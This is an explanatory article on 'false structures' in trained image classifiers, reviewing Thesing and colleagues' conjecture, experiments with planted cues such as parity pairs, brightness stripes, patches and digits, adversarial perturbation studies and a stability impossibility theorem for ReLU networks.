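# False structures in trained image classifiers and how to test for them

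## What is a false structure?

An image classifier is a computer program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "fire truck" or "cat". Most are neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic with many adjustable numbers. A training procedure sets these numbers by working through example pictures. The network's rule for telling cats from fire trucks comes from this procedure, not from a person describing what a cat looks like, so a network can label almost every picture correctly using a rule its makers never intended.

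Thesing, Antun and Hansen (2019), in *What do AI algorithms actually learn?*, called a rule for labelling pictures a false structure if it gives the right label on every picture in the training data but a wrong label on some other picture. They conjectured that the usual way of training forces networks to learn false structures. If they are right, this explains how networks can classify images very well and still fail when an image is changed too slightly for people to see.

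The training set is the collection of labelled pictures used to train the network. The test set is a separate collection that the makers hold back to measure accuracy after training. They usually create the two sets by splitting one pool of pictures at random, so the test pictures closely resemble the training pictures. Standard training adjusts the network only to reduce its error on the training set. An adversarial perturbation is a small change to a picture, chosen to make the classifier give a wrong label. A classifier is stable if very slight changes to a picture don't change the label it gives. In adversarial training, the makers perturb the training pictures to mislead the network, then adjust it until it labels the perturbed pictures correctly too, which makes it more stable.

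*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a survey of attacks for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes machine-learning systems as still vulnerable. Its examples include perturbed images that led classifiers to mistake stop signs for speed-limit signs and autonomous vehicles to drive into the oncoming lane.

### A fire truck with a blue line

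Thesing and colleagues introduce their idea with a thought experiment. A woman in a country whose language she does not know looks at a large collection of pictures, and whenever one shows a fire truck, she hears the local word for it. Every fire-truck picture also has a small but clearly visible horizontal blue line, and no other picture does. She could equally take the word to mean "fire truck", "horizontal blue line", "blue line" or just "line", because all four meanings fit everything she has seen.

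"Shows a fire truck" is the original structure, the rule that gives the correct label for every picture. The other three are false structures. They differ from one another in which changes to a fire-truck picture will break them:

| Change to the picture | "Horizontal blue line" | "Blue line" | "Line" | "Fire truck" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the line | wrong label | wrong label | wrong label | correct |
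| Rotate the line | wrong label | correct | correct | correct |
| Recolour the line | wrong label | wrong label | correct | correct |

If the test pictures carry the same blue lines as the training pictures, all four rules score 100%, so the test cannot distinguish them. If the lines in the test pictures are green, "line" still scores 100%, while both blue-line rules miss every truck. Thesing and colleagues write that an attack on the line would reduce the score of "horizontal blue line" from 100% to 0%, which is right for the pictures of trucks. Pictures without trucks, such as one of a garden with no line, would still get the correct label, "no fire truck", unless the attacker drew blue lines on them.

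Suppose a neural network is in the woman's place. Standard training uses only the error on the training set. That error is zero for all four rules, so it gives no basis for favouring the truck.

### The definition

Let $M \subset \mathbb{R}^d$ be the set of all pictures in question, each a list of $d$ pixel values. The original structure consists of predicates $\alpha_0, \dots, \alpha_N$, exactly one of which is true of each picture, and a function $f$ such that $f(x) = j$ when $\alpha_j(x)$ is true. In the example, $\alpha_1$ is "shows a fire truck" and $\alpha_0$ is "does not show a fire truck". The training set $T$ is a proper subset of $M$.

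A false structure relative to $T$ is another function $g$ with its own predicates $\beta_0, \dots, \beta_N$. It has to agree with $f$ on the training set and disagree with it somewhere else:

$$g(x) = f(x) \ \text{ for every } x \in T, \qquad C = \{x \in M \setminus T : g(x) \neq f(x)\} \neq \emptyset.$$

Every $\beta_j$ must also differ from the matching $\alpha_j$. If at least two but not all of them differ, Thesing and colleagues call this a partial false structure. To measure how bad it would be to learn $g$ instead of $f$, they suggest putting a probability measure $P$ on the pictures and using $P(C)$, the probability of drawing a picture on which $f$ and $g$ disagree.

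Whether a structure is false depends on $M$ and $T$. If the training set also included a fire truck without a line, none of the three line rules would fit it. If $M$ contained only pictures in which fire trucks always carry blue lines and nothing else does, the blue-line rule would not be false, because it would give the same answers as the original structure on every picture in $M$.

The definition is also easy to satisfy. Changing the correct rule's answer on one picture outside the training set produces a false structure, at least a partial one. If $M$ is infinite, there are infinitely many of these. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) gives the exact count for the finite case. With $n$ possible inputs, $k$ labels and $m$ training examples, $k^{n-m}$ rules fit the training set perfectly, and one of them is the correct rule.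 On any input outside the training set, these rules divide evenly among the labels, so fitting the data gives no reason by itself to expect one answer over another.

Their small example has 19 inputs and 19 outputs. A learner sees that 4 goes to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11. The rule "return the input" fits, but so does the remainder of $x + (x-4)(x-8)(x-11)$ after division by 19, which sends 0 to 9. About 288 quintillion rules fit these three examples. The problem is far worse for pictures, because there are around $10^{2466}$ different grey pictures of 32 by 32 pixels in 256 shades, and any training set contains only a tiny fraction of them.

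Philosophers know this difficulty as Nelson Goodman's new riddle of induction, which *A not-too-simple solution to Goodman's New Riddle of induction* (2025) retells. Call a thing "grue" if it is green and someone observes it before a certain future date, or if it is blue and nobody does. Every green emerald seen so far supports "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) connects the riddle to neural networks, arguing that adversarial perturbations raise the same kind of question for machine-learning researchers.

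Suppose a network fits the training set perfectly but mislabels one other picture, calling a fire truck a "bus". For that picture, its "bus" predicate is true when it should be false, and its "fire truck" predicate is false when it should be true. Two predicates therefore differ from the true ones, so the network has learned a partial false structure. If those are the only two labels, all of its predicates differ from the true ones, and the false structure is a full one.

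Taken literally, the definition makes "this network has learned a false structure" mean little more than "this network fits its training data and makes mistakes elsewhere". It also excludes any network that makes even one mistake on its training set, which is presumably unintended. The gauge $P(C)$ adds little, because if $P$ describes how test pictures arise, $P(C)$ is just the expected error rate on them. Any real content has to come from claims about what kind of false structure networks learn.

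### Neighbouring terms

Other researchers' terms for parts of this phenomenon usually refer to a cue, a pattern in the picture that goes along with a label. A false structure is a complete rule that may combine many cues.

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines a shortcut as a rule that works on both training and test pictures but fails when conditions change. It classes rules that already fail on the test pictures as overfitting, while the definition of a false structure covers both kinds of rule. A spurious feature is a cue that accompanies the label in a particular data set without being part of what the label means. An example is the water behind the birds in Waterbirds, a data set whose makers pasted birds onto land and water backgrounds (*Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training*, 2026). *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs,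 They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) calls a feature non-robust if it predicts the label on ordinary pictures but an adversarial perturbation can reverse it.

A network trained on data that contains such a cue may not rely on it. *UNMASK* (2026), which deals with text classifiers, makes this distinction in its definitions. Spurious correlations belong to the training data, and a trained model may exploit only some of them. The same holds for image classifiers. A network trained on those fire trucks could learn a false structure from the blue line, but finding out whether a given network did so takes a further test.

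### The conjecture

Thesing and colleagues conjecture that current training "forces the neural network to learn a different (false) structure". The conjecture has three parts, which they call success, instability and simplicity. The false structure correlates closely with the original one, so the network scores well. It is unstable, so adversarial perturbations can make the network misclassify images. It is also simpler than the original, so the network needs fewer examples to learn it and training reaches it more easily.

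Success means that the disagreement set $C$ is small. Instability means that $C$ comes so close to ordinary pictures that a tiny change to one can move it into $C$. Simplicity concerns how $g$ itself compares with $f$. The definition doesn't guarantee any of these properties. A false structure could be very inaccurate on new pictures, err only on pictures far from any normal photograph, or be more complicated than the truth, as the rival rule with the remainders is. Evidence can therefore count for or against the conjecture that false structures have all three properties.

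The fire truck example shows that a structure can be false without being unstable under invisible changes. Thesing and colleagues call removing the line a tiny perturbation, and it does change few pixels, but the line is clearly visible. A network that responded to any clearly visible line would have learned a simple and successful false structure, and noise too faint for a person to see need not disturb it. Such instability follows only if we also assume that the cue is faint or delicate.

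Simplicity also needs care because, as Ebtekar and colleagues point out, the length of a rule's description depends on the language it is written in. Almost any preference among rules can therefore pass for a preference for simple ones. The conjecture partly avoids this problem because it ties simplicity to two measurable things, how many examples a network needs and how readily training arrives at the rule.

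Thesing and colleagues do not expect anyone to prove the conjecture. A theorem can describe the network that minimises the training error exactly, but real training is approximate and rarely, if ever, reaches an exact minimum. They therefore compare the conjecture to a postulate of physics, such as the constancy of the speed of light, which theory and experiment can support but not prove. They draw theoretical support from an impossibility theorem. Bastounis, Hansen and Vlačić later published a version of it in *The mathematics of adversarial attacks in AI* (2021) and traced the instability to a feature that correlates well with the right answer but is itself unstable. For experimental support, Thesing and colleagues train small networks on data in which they have planted a false structure.

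The comparison with physics makes the conjecture look somewhat more testable than it is. The constancy of the speed of light has numerical consequences that a measurement could contradict, but the conjecture gives no way to work out which false structure a particular network will learn, or how close its mistakes should lie to ordinary pictures. Thesing and colleagues acknowledge this, writing that fully establishing the conjecture will take "a vast research program characterising the false structures".

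### Three findings about fooled networks

For networks that classify ordinary photographs, Thesing and colleagues rely on other people's experiments. They call the numerical evidence overwhelming and pick out three findings. In each case, they argue that a person would not make the network's mistake, so the network cannot be using the structure that a person uses.

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, used artificial evolution to make pictures. Their program altered pictures at random, kept whichever ones a trained network assigned to some class with the highest confidence, and repeated this for thousands of rounds. A network for handwritten digits soon gave 99.99% confidence to pictures that looked nothing like digits. The results for AlexNet, a network trained on 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes, depended on how the program made the pictures.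 When it altered pixels independently, which yields something like television static, the median confidence was only 21.59% after 20,000 rounds, although confidence reached 99% for 45 classes. When it evolved regular patterns instead, the median was 88.11%.

Many of these strange pictures contain recognizable features of the class they were assigned. The one that AlexNet labelled "baseball" has red stitching on a white ground, the "starfish" has the orange of a starfish and the blue of water, and the "remote control" has a grid of buttons. Nguyen and colleagues remark that evolution needed to produce only the features that set a class apart, not the rest of the object. That fits the idea of a partial rule, though this one uses features that people also notice. Their leading explanation, however, is that a classifier has to divide the whole space of possible pictures among its classes, so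 each class may receive a huge region with no training pictures, and a synthetic picture deep inside that region gets high confidence.

Strictly speaking, fooling images are not evidence of instability, because they are not slightly altered versions of other images. It is also doubtful that they meet the definition of a false structure, which has to disagree with the correct label, because static has no correct label among AlexNet's 1,000 classes. The network could not answer "none of these", so its error was assigning high confidence to one of the classes.

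In *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks*, Su, Vargas and Sakurai (2017) searched for a single pixel whose alteration would change a picture's label, using only the probabilities that the network output. Each candidate consisted of five numbers, two for the position and three for the new colour, and the search kept 400 candidates for up to 100 rounds. The headline success rate of 68.36% comes from a version of CIFAR-10, a standard set of 32-by-32-pixel colour pictures, that contained pictures which had already been blurred, rotated, clipped or speckled with bad pixels. On the original CIFAR-10 pictures, the success rates for three networks were 22.6%, 35.2% and 31.4%. On larger photographs from ImageNet, the collection used to train AlexNet, the rate was 16.04%.

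So most undamaged pictures kept their labels. The attack also puts no limit on how much the one pixel may change, so the altered pixel can be a glaring dot. A person would see the dot and still recognise the dog, so the network's error is still a failure, but it is a different weakness from sensitivity to faint changes spread over the whole picture. Vargas and Su (2019), in *Understanding the One-Pixel Attack*, which Thesing and colleagues also cite, note that a network vulnerable to the usual attacks may withstand one-pixel changes, and vice versa. Work on the attack has continued, and *A Comprehensive Review of One-Pixel Attack* (2026) lists versions for pathology images and facial expression recognition.

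The strongest of the three findings concerns universal perturbations. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, looked for one faint pattern that would change a network's label on most pictures when added to them. Their method goes through a set of pictures one at a time. Whenever the current pattern fails to change a label, it adds the smallest extra push that does, and then trims the pattern back to the permitted strength. With a limit of 10 units of brightness per pixel, where the brightest pixel in a picture is typically about 250, the patterns changed these shares of labels on 50,000 photographs that the method had not used:

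| Network | Labels changed |
|---|---|
| VGG-F | 93.7% |
| CaffeNet | 93.3% |
| ResNet-152 | 84.0% |
| GoogLeNet | 78.9% |
| VGG-16 | 78.3% |
| VGG-19 | 77.8% |

Thesing and colleagues put the share of labels changed at "more than 90%", which is true of the two networks with the highest rates. Even a rate of 78% shows that the networks are unstable. The patterns also changed between 39% and 74% of labels on networks other than the one they came from.

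### From instability to the rule

Suppose that adding a faint pattern to a picture of a fire truck changes a network's label from "fire truck" to "bus". The altered picture still shows a fire truck, so it is a point in the disagreement set $C$. This one point shows that the network departs from the original structure there, but it doesn't show which rule the network follows instead, because any number of different rules could produce the same error.

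Universal perturbations suggest that the pattern in a perturbation does not directly show the hidden cue a network uses. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed five of them for GoogLeNet, changing only the order in which their method processed the pictures. The overlap between any two never exceeded 0.1, on a scale where identical patterns score 1, and none was a better candidate for the cue than the others. The new labels also clustered on a few classes, which the researchers suspect occupy large regions of the space of pictures. If so, part of the effect comes from how the network divides up that space, and that part need not depend on any particular pattern in the photographs.

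Some perturbations seem to involve no cue at all. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) separates perturbations that change something predictive in the picture from those that exploit a quirk of one network, which it calls adversarial bugs. For each network they attacked, the researchers trained four more in the same way from different random starting points. A perturbation that also changed the outputs of the other four had probably altered a cue that all the networks had learned from the data, while one that hardly affected them had probably exploited a quirk of the original network. Very weak attacks relied on bugs to a considerable extent, and stronger ones mostly on shared cues. Randomly flipping, cropping, rotating or recolouring the pictures also undid most bugs. About 86% of pictures whose perturbations did not carry over to other networks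 went back to their original label, whereas 95% of ordinary adversarial pictures kept the wrong one. Ilyas and colleagues, who attribute much of the instability to predictive cues, also leave room for other causes.

Even when a perturbation works through a predictive cue, the cue may be ordinary. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) hypothesises that many non-robust features respond to small parts of things that people recognise, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. A network that relied heavily on noses would be easy to fool, because a nose covers few pixels. It would be unstable and would strictly meet the definition of having learned a false structure, even though people also use noses to recognise dogs.

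## What happens when a false structure is planted on purpose?

An adversarial perturbation does not show which rule a network follows. Experimenters can get closer to an answer by planting a cue in the training data. They then know at least one false structure that fits the data, and can build test examples for which it and the original structure give different labels. Thesing and colleagues did this first with pairs of numbers and then with very small pictures. Other researchers have planted cues in photographs.

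### Odd and even numbers

Each input in the first experiment is a pair of numbers, $x_1$ and $x_2$. Only $x_1$ matters for the correct label. Divide 20 by $x_1$ and round up to a whole number. The label is 1 if the result is odd and 0 if it is even:

$$f_a(x) = \left\lceil \frac{a}{x_1} \right\rceil \bmod 2, \qquad a = 20.$$

A second constant, $K = 26$, fixes the lower end of the range at $a/(K+1) = 20/27$, or about 0.741. The upper end is 1. This gives seven intervals with alternating labels:

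| $x_1$ between | $20/x_1$ rounded up | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 0.741 and 0.769 | 27 | 1 |
| 0.769 and 0.800 | 26 | 0 |
| 0.800 and 0.833 | 25 | 1 |
| 0.833 and 0.870 | 24 | 0 |
| 0.870 and 0.909 | 23 | 1 |
| 0.909 and 0.952 | 22 | 0 |
| 0.952 and 1 | 21 | 1 |

All training samples lie at least 0.01 from the ends of these intervals, so moving $x_1$ by less than 0.01 never changes the correct label.

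The cue goes into $x_2$. In the training set with the cue, $x_2$ is 0.0001 when the label is 1 and 0 when the label is 0. In the training set without it, $x_2$ is always 0. A network trained with the cue could learn the parity rule (odd or even), or it could learn "label 1 if $x_2$ is not 0". This second rule is a false structure. Changing $x_2$ by 0.0001 can change its output, whereas the parity rule tolerates changes 100 times as large.

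Thesing and colleagues trained four networks and ran each on two evaluation sets that cover the whole range of $x_1$. One set keeps the cue and the other sets $x_2$ to 0 everywhere. The possible outcomes look quite different:

| What the network has learned | With the cue | Without the cue |
|---|---|---|
| Parity rule | all correct | all correct |
| Cue rule | all correct | answers 0 everywhere |
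| Neither | some mistakes | the same mistakes |

Answering 0 everywhere is wrong for about 57% of the range, so nobody could confuse the cue rule with the parity rule here. The four networks came out as follows:

| Training samples | Cue in training? | Learned |
|---|---|---|
| 7, one in each interval | yes | cue rule |
| 5,000 | no | neither |
| 5,000 | yes | cue rule |
| 10,000 | no | parity rule |

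The paper is inconsistent about the last row. The 10,000 samples have no cue in the description of the set-up, but they do in the conclusion and the appendix. Only the version without the cue makes sense, because Thesing and colleagues also conclude that networks trained with the cue always learn the false structure. Their largest training set with the cue therefore had 5,000 samples, so their statement that the parity rule is impossible to learn from data with the cue "even with an excessive amount of samples" rests on two networks.

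Training, rather than a lack of capacity, kept the networks from learning the parity rule. Each had 104 units in its hidden layer, and Thesing and colleagues prove that a network of this size can label every input correctly, apart from those within 0.01 of a jump. Their construction sums flat-topped bumps, one for each interval with label 1. Each bump takes four units, so 16 units would be enough. In practice, though, it was much harder to train smaller networks to learn the parity rule.

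It is less clear why 5,000 samples without the cue were too few. Spread over seven short intervals, they lie only about 0.00002 apart, so they locate the intervals almost as well as 10,000 samples would. But training went through each set 30,000 times in batches of 50, so the larger set also gave the network 6 million adjustments instead of 3 million. The longer training may have mattered more than the additional data. Thesing and colleagues report one network for each training set, note that results vary with the random starting point, and do not establish how often a network learns the false structure.

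### Learning from a very small number

In one respect, such a small cue ought to be hard to learn. For each adjustable number, or weight, in the network, training calculates a gradient, which shows how the error would change if that weight changed slightly. The gradient for a weight that multiplies $x_2$ is proportional to $x_2$, so it is about 10,000 times smaller than the gradient for a similar weight on $x_1$. Plain gradient descent moves each weight in proportion to its gradient, so it would hardly move the weights on the cue.

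Thesing and colleagues trained all four networks with Adam, a method that divides each weight's step by the recent size of its own gradients. Weights with tiny gradients therefore move about as fast as the others. The experiment doesn't show whether networks trained with plain gradient descent would learn the cue as easily, or at all.

Whether the false structure is simpler depends on how simplicity is measured. The cue rule switches its answer once and the parity rule switches six times, so the cue rule is simpler by number of switches. But the cue rule has to switch within a distance of 0.0001, while the parity rule has gaps of 0.02 between the sampled parts of neighbouring intervals. The network's output therefore has to rise 200 times more steeply to follow the cue, which makes the parity rule simpler by steepness. The steep slope also makes the cue rule unstable.

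Even in this tiny example, the tests do not determine the exact rule. A network's output is continuous before rounding, so the network cannot implement "$x_2$ is not 0" exactly and has to switch somewhere between 0 and 0.0001. The evaluation sets contain only those two values, so they do not show where the switch happens or what the network does at larger values the domain allows, such as $x_2 = 0.5$.

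### Stripes that differ in brightness

The second experiment uses greyscale images of 32 by 32 pixels. Each shows a light stripe, three pixels wide, on a dark background, and the correct label is the stripe's direction, horizontal or vertical. The stripe has 30 possible positions in each direction, and the training set contains all 60 images.

The planted cue is a slight difference in brightness. If black is 0 and white is 1, every pixel in a picture with a vertical stripe is brighter by $a = 0.01$, and every pixel in a picture with a horizontal stripe is darker by the same amount. People usually cannot see this, but it shows up clearly in the sum of the pixel values. A stripe covers $3 \times 32 = 96$ of the 1,024 pixels, which leaves 928 for the background:

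$$\text{horizontal: } 96(1-a) + 928(-a) = 96 - 1024a,$$

$$\text{vertical: } 96(1+a) + 928a = 96 + 1024a.$$

With $a = 0.01$, the sums are 85.76 and 106.24. The rule "vertical if the sum is more than 96" therefore labels all the training pictures correctly without using the direction of the stripe.

A small change in brightness can make this rule misclassify a picture. Adding 0.02 to every pixel of a horizontal picture raises its sum from 85.76 to 106.24, so the rule now outputs "vertical", although the picture looks the same. Any increase above 0.01 per pixel crosses the threshold. Changing the direction of the stripe itself would require turning 87 light pixels dark and 87 dark pixels light.

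Thesing and colleagues trained a small convolutional network, a type that slides small filters across the picture, and tested it on two kinds of picture. In one, brightness goes with direction as in training. In the other, it is reversed, so that horizontal pictures are the brighter ones. The reversed pictures make a conflict test, a test in which two cues point to different labels. A network that used the direction of the stripe would score 100% on both kinds, and one that used the pixel sum would score 100% and 0%. Each result below comes from 1,000 pictures, with $a$ drawn at random from the range shown:

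| Range of $a$ | Brightness as in training | Brightness reversed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.009 to 0.010 | 100% | 0.0% |
| 0.008 to 0.009 | 100% | 0.0% |
| 0.007 to 0.008 | 98.7% | 0.0% |
| 0.006 to 0.007 | 98.5% | 0.6% |

The network clearly classifies by brightness rather than direction. Guessing would get about half the reversed pictures right. However, the last two rows do not fit the pixel-sum rule, which should give 100% and 0% for every positive $a$. Thesing and colleagues conclude that the network probably learned something close to that rule, but they do not identify the exact rule.

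A pixel-sum threshold slightly different from 96 cannot explain the network's results. Suppose the threshold is $96 + s$, with $s$ positive. A vertical picture with training brightness then gets the wrong label whenever $1024a < s$, while all horizontal ones stay correct. For $a$ between 0.007 and 0.008, the network mislabelled 1.3% of the pictures, or about 2.6% of the vertical ones, which would put $s/1024$ at about 0.00703. But then every vertical picture with $a$ below 0.007 would get the wrong label, and accuracy in the bottom row would be about 50%, not 98.5%. The network would also get about half the reversed pictures in that row right, not 0.6%. A threshold below 96 leads to the same problem with the two directions swapped.

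So the mistakes must depend on something besides the pixel sum, and the position of the stripe is a good candidate. Each of the 60 possible stripes makes up about 1.7% of a test set, so a network that mislabelled just one of them, perhaps a stripe at the edge of the picture, would have an error rate close to the 1.3% and 1.5% found. Such a network would have learned a brightness rule whose threshold varies with the position of the stripe. Sorting the mistakes by position would test this.

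The network processed all 60 pictures as a single batch ten times, so it was adjusted only ten times. The result shows how fast a network can pick up the brightness cue, but not what it would do after long training. Some runs produced slightly different false structures, so Thesing and colleagues ran the training a few times to get a network that scored exactly 0% on the reversed pictures. The table therefore describes one of their clearest cases.

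### An older version of the stripes

*Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) had already used a similar example, with lines one pixel wide, to study linear classifiers, which multiply each pixel by a fixed weight and add up the results. No linear classifier can solve this task without the brightness cue, because the horizontal lines and the vertical lines each cover every pixel exactly once, so their average pictures are the same. A linear classifier can score 100% when the cue is present, but only by using brightness.

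Fawzi and colleagues compared this with a quadratic classifier, which can also multiply pairs of pixels. On 2-by-2-pixel images, the quadratic classifier captured the direction of the line, and only a clearly visible change could fool it. They concluded that classifiers are unstable because they are too inflexible for the task.

That explanation does not fit the later experiment very well. A convolutional network can detect the direction of a stripe, because a small filter can respond to horizontal edges and not to vertical ones. The network used brightness anyway, which suggests the cause lies in training. The case would be stronger if Thesing and colleagues had also reported results for a network trained on stripes without the brightness cue, as they did for the parity rule. Ten adjustments may be too few to learn direction from 60 pictures.

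### Patches and digits in photographs

Numbers and stripes are far simpler than photographs, and in both experiments the cue was present in every training example that was supposed to have it. In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, Bacha and George (2025) varied how often a cue appeared in photographs. They trained networks on the dogs, ships and automobiles from CIFAR-10, with a coloured square in the lower right corner of some dog pictures. They raised the share of dog pictures with a square from 0% to 100% in 17 steps and trained a new network at each step. They then tested the networks on ordinary dog pictures and on ship pictures with the square added.

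As the share of training dogs with a square rose, the networks increasingly labelled ships with a square as dogs. Accuracy also fell on dogs without a square, but much later, when nearly all the training dogs had one. This makes sense because every training picture with a square shows a dog, whatever the share, while a missing square is only weak evidence against a dog as long as many dogs lack one. If half the dogs have no square, the network has to recognise them in some other way, so it can learn the combined rule "dog if there is a square or if it looks like a dog". That rule is a false structure, but a test on ordinary photographs would not reveal it.

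Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025), in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, give exact figures for a similar experiment with all ten CIFAR-10 classes. They blended a handwritten digit into the upper left corner of every picture. The digit matched the class in 15 of every 16 training pictures in one version, and in 127 of every 128 in another. The remaining training pictures and all the test pictures had random digits. The table shows the percentage of test pictures that two kinds of network mislabelled. ResNet-18 is a convolutional network, and DeiT-Ti is a vision transformer, which cuts a picture into patches and learns how they relate. "Pretrained" means the network had first learned from ImageNet.

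| Network | Digit | Random in training | Matches in 15 of 16 | Matches in 127 of 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | strong | 7.0% | 25.6% | 48.4% |
| ResNet-18 | faint | 6.7% | 19.8% | 35.1% |
| DeiT-Ti | strong | 18.9% | 41.8% | 63.3% |
| DeiT-Ti | faint | 18.7% | 20.8% | 25.2% |
| ResNet-18, pretrained | strong | 4.3% | 11.5% | 25.3% |
| DeiT-Ti, pretrained | strong | 3.4% | 8.6% | 17.5% |

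A network that used only the digit would mislabel about 90% of the test pictures, because a random digit matches the class one time in ten. None of these networks comes close to that, so all of them still used the object to some extent, even those in the last column, where only about 390 of the 50,000 training pictures had a random digit. Pretraining reduced the damage considerably.

The effect of a planted cue also depends on the network. In *Shortcut Learning Susceptibility in Vision Classifiers*, Suhail and Sethi (2025) planted a white square whose position indicated the class. In all four data sets, vision transformers relied on it most and convolutional networks least. Larger training steps and longer training both increased this reliance. Tsoy and Konstantinov's results with strong digits show the same order for networks without pretraining, at least in the final error rates. With faint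 digits the order is reversed. The transformer's error rises by about 7 percentage points in the last column, compared with 28 for the convolutional network. A ranking of networks by their susceptibility to shortcuts may therefore hold only for one kind of cue.

### A cue without exceptions

Even a single pixel can be enough to mislead a classifier if the cue has no exceptions in the training data. In *One-Pixel Shortcut*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2022) chose one pixel position and one colour for each CIFAR-10 class and changed that pixel in every training picture of the class. A ResNet-18 trained on these pictures labelled only 15.56% of ordinary test pictures correctly, compared with 94.01% after normal training and 10% for random guessing.

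The altered pictures still showed their objects clearly, and a network trained on ordinary pictures labelled 99.52% of them correctly. A good rule for this training set therefore existed, but training did not produce it. Wu and colleagues also ran a conflict test by moving the pixel changes to other pictures. Their network gave the label that went with the pixel change in 72.43% of cases. A pixel that reliably indicates the label during training thus does far more harm than the one-pixel attack of Su and colleagues, which alters a picture only after training.

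A network can also lose a good rule it has already learned. Zhang, Ren and colleagues (*Stable but Wrong*, 2026) first trained a ResNet-18 on ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures and then added a fixed patch to one class. Training error kept falling while accuracy on ordinary test pictures of that class declined, so training error alone would not have revealed the problem. Wu and colleagues saw something similar when they continued training a good network on their altered pictures. Pretraining seems to give less protection when the training data contain no exceptions to the cue.

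### From planted cues to ordinary photographs

These experiments show that training can lead a network to rely on a cue even when the data also support the original structure and the network could represent that structure. They cannot show how often this happens with ordinary photographs, because the experimenters decide how reliable and noticeable the cue is. Real cues usually have exceptions, and the digit experiment shows how much even a few exceptions can matter.

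These experiments also provide little evidence for the instability part of the conjecture. The squares and the stronger digits are plainly visible, like the blue line on the fire trucks, so relying on them need not make a network unstable. In the two experiments by Thesing and colleagues, the learned rules are unstable, but only because the researchers chose cues of size 0.0001 and 0.01. Testing whether training on photographs favours fragile cues over robust ones requires evidence from cues that nobody planted.

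Selecting pictures instead of altering them comes closer to real conditions. Zhang and colleagues did this with chest X-rays. In their training set, every picture of an enlarged heart was taken from front to back, and every normal picture from back to front. This perfect link was still artificial. The network scored 97.9% on held-out pictures with the same link. When the researchers swapped the directions, accuracy fell to about 40%. A network that used only the direction would have scored 0%, so this one probably used a mixture of cues.

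The details of results for planted cues may also not carry over to natural ones. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (2026) compares methods for reducing the use of shortcuts. When a cue was planted in pictures of handwritten digits, the methods did not substantially outperform ordinary training until more than 85% of the training pictures with the cue had the matching label. In chest X-rays, where the cue was the patient's sex and the task was to detect fluid around the lungs, differences between the methods appeared at lower percentages. A correlation that looks harmless in a planted experiment could therefore cause problems in a hospital.

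The biggest difference is that experimenters know what they planted. Bacha and George put a red square on pictures of sheep and trained a network to tell sheep from cows. The network then often labelled ordinary sheep as cows, because the square was missing. They examined one of these mistakes with Grad-CAM, a common method for highlighting the parts of a picture that influenced a label. It mainly highlighted the sheep, since it cannot highlight a square that isn't there. The square showed up only when they traced the mistake back to the training pictures that had influenced it most. Zhang and colleagues could correct some planted errors with targeted examples, but they also had to specify in advance which error to test for. They write that their experiments provide no general method for discovering unknown errors.

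## Can it be proved that accurate networks will be unstable?

A theorem can cover every network of a given size, however it was trained, while an experiment covers only the networks that somebody trained. Thesing and colleagues base the theoretical case for their conjecture on such a theorem. Bastounis and colleagues circulated their version in 2021 and published it in a journal in November 2025.

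The theorem concerns ReLU networks, in which each unit adds a constant to a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs the result if it is positive and 0 otherwise. For certain classification problems, once there is enough data, every ReLU network of a fixed size either mislabels some of the examples or is unstable, meaning that it labels them correctly but gets them wrong after a tiny change. Yet a network of another size labels the same examples correctly and is stable.

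### The theorem with its quantities

The problems use the parity function from the experiment with pairs of numbers, in which the label depends on whether $a/x_1$, rounded up, is odd or even. Because $x_1$ can be arbitrarily close to 0, the labels alternate over infinitely many intervals, which get narrower towards 0. The data contain one point from each interval. Each point's second coordinate, $x_2$, is a small number $\delta$ if the label is 1, and 0 if the label is 0. Points closer to $x_1 = 0$ appear less often.

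Suppose someone decides that a change smaller than $\epsilon$ counts as tiny, and makes $\delta$ smaller than that. They choose a network whose hidden layers have $N_1, \dots, N_{L-1}$ units, and then draw $r$ training examples and $s$ validation examples at random. The theorem applies if

$$r+s \;\geq\; C \max\left\{p^{-3},\; q^{3/2}\big[(N_1+1)\cdots(N_{L-1}+1)\big]^{3/2}\right\}.$$

Here $C$ is a constant, $p$ is the permitted probability of an unlucky draw, and $q$ is a number of examples. With probability above $1-p$, some network of the chosen size labels all the examples correctly. But for every network of that size, some single change, smaller than $\epsilon$ and altering at most two coordinates, makes the network wrong on at least $q$ of the examples. Some network of a different size labels all the examples correctly and still does so under small enough changes.

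The failure affects every network of the chosen size, so the training method makes no difference. Bastounis and colleagues point out that in these problems adversarial training can make a network more stable only by making it less accurate. More data does not help either, because a larger sample allows a larger $q$.

### Why a fixed size is not enough

The proof has two steps. The first shows that even a very small network can classify every input correctly. The network multiplies $x_2$ by $1/\delta$ and ignores $x_1$. If $\delta$ is 0.0001, the weight is 10,000, and the output is exactly 1 when the cue is present and 0 when it is absent. One unit in each layer is enough, however many intervals there are. But subtracting 0.0001 from $x_2$ changes every output of 1 to 0.

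The second step removes the cue, leaving the network with only $x_1$. As $x_1$ varies, the output of a single ReLU unit is a line with one bend. A hidden layer of 104 units, the size that Thesing and colleagues used, can therefore produce at most 104 bends, which divide the network's output into at most 105 straight pieces. Each piece crosses the threshold between the two labels at most once.

If 315 points have alternating labels, at least one of the 105 pieces must contain three neighbouring points, and the network gets at least one of them wrong. Adding layers multiplies the number of pieces, so two hidden layers of 104 units allow up to 105 × 105 = 11,025. But any fixed size has a limit, and enough data will exceed it. Beyond that limit, a network that labels all the original points correctly must be using the cue, and a change of size $\delta$ is enough to remove the cue.

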